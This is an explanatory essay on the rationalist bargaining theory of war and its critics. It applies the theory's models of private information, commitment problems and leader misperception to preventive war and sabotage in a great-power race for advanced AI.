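# Psychological and Domestic-Politics Challenges to Rationalist Accounts of AI-Era Conflict

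## The bargaining account of war and its assumptions

The bargaining theory of war is a family of models in international relations in which war is a failed negotiation. If two states want the same thing and fighting over it would hurt them both, there should be some way to divide it that leaves both better off than fighting would. The theory is meant to explain why they don't agree on one. Strategists now use the same reasoning to forecast what a government would do if a rival were about to pull far ahead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics object that leaders misjudge their odds, fear losses, interpret rivals' actions harshly, and answer to publics and interest groups at home. How much these objections matter for the forecasts depends on what the theory assumes.

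Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the bargaining view of war displaced an older one. In the older view, a state fought because it wanted something and victory was worth the losses. They treat the bargaining view's place in widely used textbooks as a sign that the change is complete (Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite). Under the bargaining view, a conflict of interest does not explain a war, because most pairs of states with conflicting interests never fight.

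### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard formulation of the puzzle of why wars recur even though they are costly. He argued that the usual explanation, that a state fights when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, is insufficient. Even a state that expects to come out ahead would do better to get the same result without fighting, and so would its opponent. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two from settling beforehand.

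Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and A wins with probability p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize, so fighting is worth p - cA to A and 1 - p - cB to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p - cA to war, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB. The settlements between those two points, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range.

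With p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists as long as war has any cost. If A were weaker, with p = 0.3, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.4 and be just as wide. Relative power determines who gets the better deal but does not by itself affect whether war breaks out. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that cares intensely about the prize has a small c even if it expects heavy casualties.

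In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result depends on three conditions. First, there must be one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Second, the states must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought few leaders had failed this condition, with Hitler a possible exception. Third, the prize must be divisible. Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if it is not, the two sides could still draw lots, with each side's chance of getting the prize equal to its chance of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting, so the real obstacle is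 that neither can trust the other to honour the draw.

### Private information

One reason states fail to agree on a settlement that both prefer to war is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to lie about them.

In this example, p = 0.7 and cA = 0.1 again, and A makes a single demand that B can accept or fight over. A does not know B's costs, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they are 0.1 and a 60 per cent chance that they are 0.3. B would accept a demand of 0.8 in either case. It would accept a demand for the whole prize only if its costs are high, and would otherwise fight a war worth 0.6 to A. Demanding the whole prize yields A an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is better than 0.8. A rational state therefore accepts a 40 per cent risk of a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

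Asking B does not help, because B would claim to have low costs even if its costs were high. A signal is believable only if a less determined state would not want to send it, and signals of this kind, such as mobilising troops, raise the danger of war. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders, whose foreign secretary had already predicted some "blustering in St. Petersburg", discounted the warning.

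Hidden strength can lead to war just as hidden resolve can. On the eve of war in 1904, Russian leaders thought their forces were almost certain to beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. These estimates added up to well over 100 percent, which narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war and can eliminate it. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's reforms than Russia did. Fearon argued that Japan could not share this knowledge because Russia would not have believed a bare announcement, and a convincing one would have revealed the war plan.

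Powell found two weaknesses in explanations of war based on incomplete information. Each side in a long war should learn what the other can do, yet many such wars continue for years after that. He also thought these explanations are wrong about the late 1930s. Britain fought as it became more certain that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was unsure how much would satisfy Hitler.

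### Commitment problems and preventive war

A commitment problem can prevent a bargain even when the two sides agree completely about their strength and aims. One side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once its power has grown, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce their promises. The most important case is preventive war, which a declining state begins to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

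A two-period example shows the mechanism. A is now the declining state, the side that expects to lose relative power, and B is the rising state. They dispute a prize worth 1 today and another prize worth 1 tomorrow. A war today settles both. A would win it with probability p1, but if A waits, its chance in a war tomorrow is only p2. War costs each side 0.1, and A makes the offer tomorrow. A fights today if

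2·p1 - cA > 1 + p2 + cB.

The left side is the value to A of fighting now: a chance p1 of holding the prize in both periods, less the cost of one war. The right side is the most A can get from peace. The 1 is today's whole prize, the most B can concede. The p2 + cB is A's share tomorrow. B could then get 1 - p2 - cB by fighting, so A has to offer B that much and keeps the rest.

Let p1 be 0.7.

| | A's chance falls to p2 = 0.4 | A's chance falls to p2 = 0.1 |
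|---|---|---|
| Value to A of war today | 1.4 - 0.1 = 1.3 | 1.4 - 0.1 = 1.3 |
| Most that peace can give A | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| Outcome | Peace is possible | A attacks today |

B can prevent war in the milder case by conceding at least 0.8 of today's prize, but in the steeper case even conceding all of it is not enough. The threshold between these two outcomes is p2 = 0.2.

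The steeper case also has bargains that both sides prefer to war. If A held 0.7 of the prize in each period, A would get 1.4 and B would get 0.6, while they expect 1.3 and 0.5 from a war today. But tomorrow B could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.3. B may sincerely wish today that it could commit to accepting 0.3 tomorrow, but A knows that B will want more by then, so A attacks today.

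The costs of war matter again here. If war costs each side 0.2, war today is worth 1.2 to A and peace is worth up to 1.3, so the steep decline no longer leads to an attack. The bargaining procedure also matters. Fearon's version runs over infinitely many periods and has the rising state make the demands. If B made tomorrow's offer in the two-period example, it would leave A only p2 - cA, and in the milder case peace would be worth at most 1.3, the same as war. A forecast of peace can therefore depend on who makes the offer, which nobody could observe in advance.

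Powell generalized the condition to cover coups and civil wars as well. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than agreement would save. In the steep case, B could secure 0.5 by fighting today and 0.8 by fighting tomorrow, an increase of 0.3, which exceeds the 0.2 that agreement would save. Powell showed that the same mechanism explains the other two commitment problems in Fearon's article: the temptation to attack when striking first gives a large advantage, and disputes over territory that would make its new owner stronger.

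The declining state in this model attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. It can have this motive without thinking the rival greedy or hostile, because the opportunities the rival will have tomorrow are enough. Fearon saw something of this in the events of 1914, when German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. The fear made them more willing to risk war, but he did not claim that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside. He also noted that a rising state may give away or limit the sources of its new strength, if it can, to avoid attack. In the steep case, B would gain by limiting its own growth enough to keep A's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.2 or more.

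### What the model takes for granted

The example uses one p1, one cA and one value of the prize for each state, as if a state were a person with a single set of preferences. This is the unitary-actor assumption, and it does not hold for a cabinet whose members want different things, because such a cabinet has no single cA.

The bargaining account assumes a demanding form of rationality, in which leaders revise their probability estimates correctly as information arrives and two leaders with the same information reach the same estimate. If two general staffs study the same facts and disagree about who would win because war is complicated, Fearon counted that as bounded rationality (reasoning within the limits of human ability) and left it outside the theory. The account also assumes that the costs of war fall on whoever chooses it. A leader who orders a war but bears little of its cost has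 a smaller cA than the country as a whole.

Fearon opened his article by setting aside two rival explanations of war: that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. In a footnote he wrote that he believed the second was very important in practice. He added that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject, but a cumbersome one. He also departed from the unitary-actor assumption when he listed the ways a state can make a threat believable. One way is for its leader to make an announcement that would be politically damaging at home if it proved false. This works only if someone at home can punish the leader.

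More damagingly, Fearon admits in his conclusion that he knew of no clear case in any international crisis where a government took a rival's refusal to back down as evidence that the rival was stronger than it had supposed and its own chances were worse. If hidden military strength often mattered, rational governments should reason this way, and diplomatic records should show it. Leaders do, however, very often revise their view of a rival's will to fight. Fearon allowed that bounded rationality might be the more important source of disagreement about relative power. This is one scholar's reading of the records as of 1995, and an argument from absence, but he is the theory's main author, and his admission concerns the probabilities on which every calculation above depends.

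Even a model with the right assumptions would not predict individual wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is close to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory yields claims about what makes war more or less likely, and a challenge to it must yield the same kind of claim for the two to be compared.

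### Iraq and the call for a behavioural theory

The best-known challenge from a scholar sympathetic to the theory is Lake's (2010) *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, which examines the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Lake agreed with the theory's focus on strategic interaction and accepted that there was a real commitment problem, because Saddam Hussein could not credibly promise to stay without weapons of mass destruction. But he argued that factors outside the theory made this problem insoluble. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send Washington a clear signal while other audiences were listening. Lake also argued that hidden information was not the main obstacle and that each government had deluded itself. He added that the theory leaves out the costs of governing a country after victory and the influence of domestic interest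 groups, both of which contributed to the war. He concluded that the field needs a new behavioural theory of war based on how people actually form beliefs and make choices.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, answered that a strictly rationalist account is enough. Earlier models took shifts in power as given, but Debs and Monteiro treated them as the result of an investment that a state chooses to make and that takes time to produce results. If the other side could observe the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive strike would deter it and there would be no war. War becomes possible when a state might arm in secret. It becomes more likely as detection gets less reliable, and as the harm a state expects from fighting a preventive war falls relative to the shift in power the war would prevent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials trusted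 their intelligence less and feared the consequences of an Iraqi bomb more, while the 1991 war had led them to expect a victory with few losses. The United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme but could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons.

Replying to Debs and Monteiro, Lake said that they agreed on far more than they disputed, but he questioned their reading of the facts. He argued that practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, so it is hard to see where the uncertainty was. Saddam, facing almost certain invasion, had every reason to prove that he had no such programme, yet for years he did the opposite. Lake thought that he was trying to deter Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority. The administration defined success as removing Saddam and did not consider the anarchy that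 might follow, perhaps on purpose, since an honest estimate would have reduced its public support.

Debs and Monteiro maintained that officials were unsure and could not rule a programme out. They also argued that misperceptions and multiple audiences, though part of the history, were not necessary for the war and so were not really causes of it. Their best evidence is the comparison with North Korea, because it explains the choice between targets, which a general charge of self-delusion does not. They conceded, however, that a rationalist account cannot explain why the administration saw a possible Iraqi bomb as such a momentous shift. This leaves much of Lake's case unanswered. In the terms of the two-period example, the administration acted on very low values of p2 and cA, and both were badly wrong. The inequality may describe its reasoning well enough, but someone who used realistic values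 would probably have predicted peace.

The defenders' remaining argument is about method. Fearon held that nobody can say how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing what rational, unitary states would do in the same position. Debs and Monteiro added that a theory which lets states act in any suboptimal way is compatible with every outcome and so cannot be wrong. Both points support keeping the model as a baseline from which to measure departures, but neither shows that it forecasts well. Lake and Wan still name the rationality of decision-makers as the theory's major challenge. Some researchers have responded by building flawed reasoning into the models, while many others keep the rational decision-maker and replace the state with a leader, an adviser or a public with its own incentives.

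Debs and Monteiro asked critics to treat irrationality "as a starting point, not a concluding remark" by naming the bias and the cases it should explain better. The two-period example shows fairly precisely what this requires. War is worth 0.2 less than peace when A's chance drops to 0.4, and 0.1 more when it drops to 0.1. A bias or a private interest changes the prediction only if it moves one of the terms in a known direction by more than the gap between war and peace.

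## How strategists apply the account to advanced AI

Both mechanisms in Fearon's account, private information and commitment problems, carry over to a race for advanced AI. Satellites can show where a rival's data centres are and roughly how large they are, but not which algorithms run inside them, so a government knows far more about its own progress than its rival does. The commitment problem could be severe, because a state that pulled far enough ahead might become impossible for any coalition to dislodge, and nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises.

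Strategists who use the account to make forecasts have to add assumptions about AI and about governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) states two of them openly: that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors who put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who uses these assumptions to justify an American race for superintelligence must also accept that the race makes a great-power war more likely. Nobody has yet seen this military advantage in use, so a government deciding whether to attack would have to act on its beliefs about it.

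### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known application is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none makes the bid. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically destroying the machines. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the central premise that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether the rival keeps control of it or loses it.

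In bargaining terms, MAIM is a threat of preventive attack that nobody has to carry out if it works. As in Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq, the threat works reliably only if each side can observe what the other is building.

The reply from the research organisation RAND is strongest on this point. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their objections. They argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They also argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it, which gives both sides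 a reason to hurry. The RAND researchers feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

The point about hundreds of targets is a stronger objection to physical destruction than to covert sabotage of a few important projects, which MAIM also includes. The point about thresholds applies to both. For MAIM to keep the peace, the threatening government has to recognise when a rival's project becomes dangerous, and the racing government has to work out where that limit lies and believe the threat. Otherwise, the threatening government can see danger too early and attack a harmless project, or the racing government may take the threat for a bluff and continue until it is attacked. Nuclear deterrence in the Cold War required less judgement from leaders because each side threatened to retaliate for a nuclear strike, which is harder to miss than a dangerous level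 of technical progress.

### When a preventive attack would pay

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

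The preventive-war condition depends on expectations about how large the advantage from AGI would be, how fast it would arrive, how long it would last, whether an attack would succeed and what losses it would bring. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about several of these in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

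The size of the power shift a leader expects depends on which capabilities he thinks AGI will bring. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists four that advocates of AGI have predicted: offensive power that no other state can resist, defences that no enemy can penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who expects another state to gain all four will think that his own country's chance of winning a later war, p2 in the two-period example, is close to zero, while one who expects only the growth may think it has barely changed.

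Speed matters because Powell's condition depends on how much the rising side gains from one period to the next. A shift that would cause war if it happened in one step may not if it is spread over many, since the rising state can make a new concession at each step. Mazarr expects a gradual shift because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies.

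The longer a rising state's dominance will last, the stronger the declining state's reason to fight now. Suppose that the two sides are evenly matched today, that each period's prize is worth 1, and that the rising state will be able to take the whole prize, without loss to itself, in each of n later periods. A war today decides who gets today's prize and all the later ones. War is therefore worth 0.5(1 + n) - cA to the declining state, where cA is its loss from fighting, while peace is worth at most 1, the whole of today's prize. If the rising state's dominance lasts for only one later period, war is worth 1 - cA, and the declining state keeps the peace however small its loss from fighting would be. If the dominance lasts for nine, war is worth 5 - cA, and the declining state would fight even if its loss from fighting were almost four times a single period's prize.

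There are reasons to doubt that a lead would last that long. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone fairly close together, and think uncertainty about how long a lead will last makes dramatic moves less attractive. Jackson (2026) makes the related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a competitive national strategy should rest on resilience and risk management. But a leader convinced that the first state to reach AGI will stay ahead for good is in effect using a very large n.

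An attack's chances of success depend on its target, which Mueller notes could be laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models or the people who build them. The American AI industry is hard to cripple because it is large and varied, but defending most of it achieves little if an attacker can choose the parts left exposed. Poor odds deter an attacker only if the attempt is expensive, and some methods, such as hacking, cost very little. The risk of retaliation also depends on the method. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously but might hope to hide a cyberattack or sabotage, though an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

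One possible reason for Burdette and Demelash's ranking comes from the bargaining model. Suppose that war costs are 0.1 for each side and that the attacker expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.4.

| | Attacker has a monopoly on AGI and expects its rival to catch up | Attacker is level with its rival and expects to lose the race |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning, today and later | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.1 |
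| Value of war today | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Most that peace can give | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Outcome | Attack | Peace is possible |

The state with the monopoly is the declining state here, because it will never again be this strong relative to its rival. The numbers are only illustrative. A belief in permanent dominance could reverse the second result, as the nine-period case shows.

The newsletter Import AI covered a revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and answered the study's question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It also described a dilemma for policy advisers. If they explain to officials how much powerful AI might change the world, they may create the belief that makes an attack tempting. The alternative is to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

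### A model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the earlier decision of whether to race at all. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the risk of catastrophe, including misuse, loss of control over the AI and great-power instability.

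A country whose rival keeps to the baseline improves its expected payoff by (0.5 - x)(A - B) if it accelerates, and pays c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.

Both countries then accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3, so the gain from accelerating alone is 1.2. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
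|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 4.8 | 3.8 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable if the countries can reach it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down by itself gets 3.8 instead of 5.

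In the model, the two governments have the same perceptions of the benefits and risks, an assumption the paper lists among its limitations. If one government thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 2, the first accelerates in any case. The second, if it sees this coming, compares 5 with 3.8 and accelerates too. One government's low estimate of the danger is therefore enough to start the race. Restraint requires both governments to hold the high estimate and to trust each other to act on it.

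Beliefs about timing enter when Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again and again. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country settles on one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 - p)/p) × ((0.5 - x)(A - B) - c) < C - F,

where C is a country's return in a round when both keep to the baseline and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With c at 1, the second bracket equals 0.2. If p is 0.9, C has to exceed F by only about 0.02, but if p is 0.5 it has to exceed F by 0.2. Governments that think AGI is close are therefore harder to hold back, whether or not they are right about the date. The result also depends on steady development paying better than a solo sprint in the meantime, which may well be false.

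*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the basic game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" (sudden, destabilising military breakthroughs), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes made the competition less stable each time. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI. MAIM relies on the prospect of sabotage to restrain both sides, whereas in Root's basic game both sides sabotage each other.

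### Nuclear weapons and the mistaken leader

In his paper for the 2025 collection, Fearon disputes the size of the shift. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, which has 7 per cent of its population and a tiny economy by comparison. An AGI-driven boom in the economy or in conventional arms would not change this. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence.

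Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear rival or reliably block its retaliation. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a full test beforehand. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became excellent, the defender could smuggle small warheads into the enemy's country. Fearon allows that AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces for a time, and that the arms race to restore them would bring its own dangers. He concludes that an AGI lead gives limited leverage over a nuclear state's vital interests, and so less reason to race or strike first. In the model's terms, a nuclear-armed declining state should not expect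 its p2 to fall very far.

This argument concerns what AGI can do, but a leader might believe something else. Fearon considers the case where the leader of the state that is ahead wrongly thinks he can disarm his rival, and guesses that a planned first strike would still be unlikely. One of his reasons is that the operation is too complex to test. That restrains only a leader who understands the problem, and a leader whose advisers have talked him into the plan has stopped worrying about it. Fearon's stronger reason is that even a leader who overrates the odds would rarely think the political gain worth the risk. Fearon considers it more likely that two states in an intense crisis would each come to fear that the other was about to strike.

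The opposite mistake, in which the leader of the declining state wrongly thinks that his rival will soon be safe from retaliation, is closer to the preventive-war problem. Fearon's analysis can persuade such a leader that he is wrong, but if he is not persuaded, only part of its protection remains. The rival's nuclear weapons work today, so a large attack on its AI industry would put the attacker's cities at risk, whatever its leader believes about the future. That raises cA and should prevent many wars. It may not be enough for a leader who expects permanent subjection, because he weighs the costs of war against stakes he thinks are enormous. It also does little to prevent deniable sabotage, which is unlikely to bring a nuclear reply but might later escalate.

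Mueller argues that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe and expect about it. He does not infer that war is likely, because even a frightened government has to decide that force is a good idea, and leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. Chinese leaders might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then apply it better themselves. But Mueller also observes that major wars often happen because clever leaders with reasonably good information decide badly, citing Japan's desperate choice of war in 1941. He advises the country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to oversell it.

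### Ambiguity, speed and resilience

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or how they would respond to pressure. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress that governments could observe would shorten this period, and AGI might then help them foresee how a rival would interpret a move. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Competitors already neglect safety and security to keep up, and the military balance might change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to work out deterrence and set up ways to communicate. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about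 to become useless might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply by the end of 2027. They also describe different mechanisms. Kreps is mostly concerned with private information, a problem that openness can reduce. Brundage describes something closer to a commitment problem, which openness could make worse, because a declining state that can clearly see its rival's progress might learn that it has only a few months left to act. Kreps's remedy of openness is therefore safest if what governments see reassures them. She concedes that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy.

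It is hard to establish what leaders currently believe. Mazarr reports that neither the United States nor China seems to expect a sudden, decisive shift. American officials and AI executives assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese opinion describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He expects progress to be visibly uneven enough to calm both governments, though he accepts that a single visible threshold could change their minds. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, is more pessimistic. It argues that China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads, but that policymakers seem to treat falling behind in AI as a total loss and no leader would tolerate having 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability. Its evidence is mainly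 public statements, such as the American National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future", and leaders can say such things to win budgets without being ready to fight over them. Mazarr's evidence is no firmer, since it consists largely of second-hand reports about officials and experts.

Some RAND researchers have responded with strategies that depend less on leaders reading a rival correctly. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to protect its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons,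 without trying to win the race or slow it. In the model, these measures lower an attacker's chance of success and raise p2 for a state that falls behind. They help with a mistaken leader only if he notices them and draws the right conclusion. An insecure rival might instead see a hardened AI industry as preparation to withstand retaliation, and Mueller warns that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure a rival.

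## Models of leaders who misjudge odds or fear losses

A declining state chooses between war and peace using its own estimate of the odds, so a modeller can represent a leader who misjudges them by changing that one number. Representing a leader who fears losses takes a larger change to the model, because he may know the odds exactly and still value the outcomes differently from the bargainer in Fearon's account. Either change can produce a war that the standard model rules out, but the remedy depends on whether the leader misjudges the odds or fears losses.

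### False beliefs about the odds

In the two-period example, A is the declining state, with a 0.7 chance of winning today, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose its true chance tomorrow will be 0.4. A's decision depends on what its leader believes.

| Belief of A's leader | Value of war today | Most that peace can give | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 0.7 today, 0.4 tomorrow | 1.3 | 1.5 | Peace is possible |
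| Too gloomy about tomorrow: 0.7, then 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | A attacks |
| Too confident about today: 0.85, then 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | A attacks |
| Too confident about both: 0.85, then 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.65 | Peace is possible |

A mistake about today's odds counts twice as much as one about tomorrow's, because a war today decides who gets both prizes. Overrating today's odds by a little more than 0.1 is enough to start a war, while underrating tomorrow's takes an error of more than 0.2. A leader who overrates his forces equally in both periods also expects to do well if he waits, so his error has to exceed 0.2 as well. Overconfidence about the present is more dangerous when combined with alarm about the future, as it would be if a government trusted its hackers to cripple a rival's data centres this year and believed forecasts that the rival would be unbeatable next year.

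Smaller mistakes increase the share B must concede to avoid war. If A's leader thinks his chance of winning will fall to 0.3, B has to concede 0.9 of today's prize instead of 0.8. B would rather do so than fight, but if it does not know what A's leader believes, it may offer only 0.85, which would lead to war.

Mistakes can also prevent wars. If A's chance were going to fall to 0.1 but its leader expected 0.4, he would accept a peace that a well-informed leader would reject. False beliefs therefore do not in general make war more likely. Predicting more war requires evidence from outside the model that leaders tend to make the mistakes that lead to war.

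A model of a well-informed leader can mispredict how often leaders attack even when their beliefs are right on average, so defenders of the rational model can't simply reply that the errors of gloomy and hopeful leaders cancel out. Suppose that half of all leaders in A's position expect a chance of 0.1 tomorrow and the other half expect 0.7. Their average belief of 0.4 is correct, but half of them attack. Errors cancel only if someone combines the estimates before deciding, as a leader does when he averages those of advisers who worked independently. Advisers who all rely on the same alarming intelligence report will share its mistake, and averaging their estimates won't remove it.

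A related reply is that competition weeds out those who misjudge. This is more plausible for firms, which make similar decisions repeatedly, than for leaders, who may face a choice about preventive war once in a career. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a failed war, but that penalty comes too late to stop the war. It also falls on leaders who lose, whether or not they misjudged. The leader who attacks because he wrongly expects a collapse still has a 0.7 chance of winning, and if he wins, nobody will see that the collapse was not coming.

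### Optimism on both sides

When two governments bargain over a single prize, a shared mistake about the odds does not prevent a settlement. If both think A's chance of winning is 0.85 when it is really 0.7, the bargaining range moves but stays 0.2 wide. If each overrates its own chance by more than 0.1, however, their estimates add up to more than 1.2 and no settlement satisfies both. A shared mistake can still cause a preventive war. If both governments wrongly expect A's chance to fall to 0.1, A attacks even though they agree about everything.

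Theorists dispute whether two rational governments could go to war because both were optimistic about winning. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that they could not. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own result, and decide whether to bet on having the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. A roll of 3 or lower is more likely to lose than win, so neither will bet on one. If Bob agrees to bet, Alice can therefore at best tie with a 4. Bob reasons the same way, so both now need at least a 5. But then a 5 can at best tie, which leaves only a 6, and two sixes would tie and waste the fee. Neither of them ever bets. Governments with encouraging private reports about their armies should reason the same way, because a rival's willingness to fight is evidence that their own chances are worse than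 those reports suggest.

Fey and Ramsay showed that this conclusion holds under some departures from rationality. In their model, war remains impossible if leaders fail to learn something because they are inattentive or sometimes ignore bad news. It becomes possible if, for instance, a leader is so certain of something false that he rules out the situation he is actually in.

The proof assumes that either government can always avoid war by choosing a settlement procedure. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that this lets a government impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers to fight. In the standard model they defend, a state makes a single demand, as in the earlier example, but it doesn't know the rival's strength rather than its costs. War follows only if the state is optimistic enough to risk a large demand and the rival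 is in fact strong, which they count as optimism on both sides. Their objection is persuasive for preventive war, because a government that fears a rival's AI lead can attack no matter what the rival proposes.

They also distinguished this rational optimism from biased optimism. A leader who is convinced of his own superiority, and thinks his opponent cannot see it, will learn nothing from the opponent's resolve. He may even be willing to fight to teach the opponent a lesson.

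### Differing priors and private information

Fearon's account gives both states the same prior, which is the probability they start from before seeing any evidence. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped this requirement. In their model, the advantage in war shifts back and forth at random, and the two states begin with different priors about who would win if they fought to the end. Historians could check the model's prediction that a later dispute is less likely to turn into fighting after a long war than after a short one. If fighting does resume, it is likely to be shorter when the earlier war was long and destructive. Fighting presumably gives both sides evidence they previously lacked or did not accept. One covert attack on a data centre would provide much less of this evidence than a long war.

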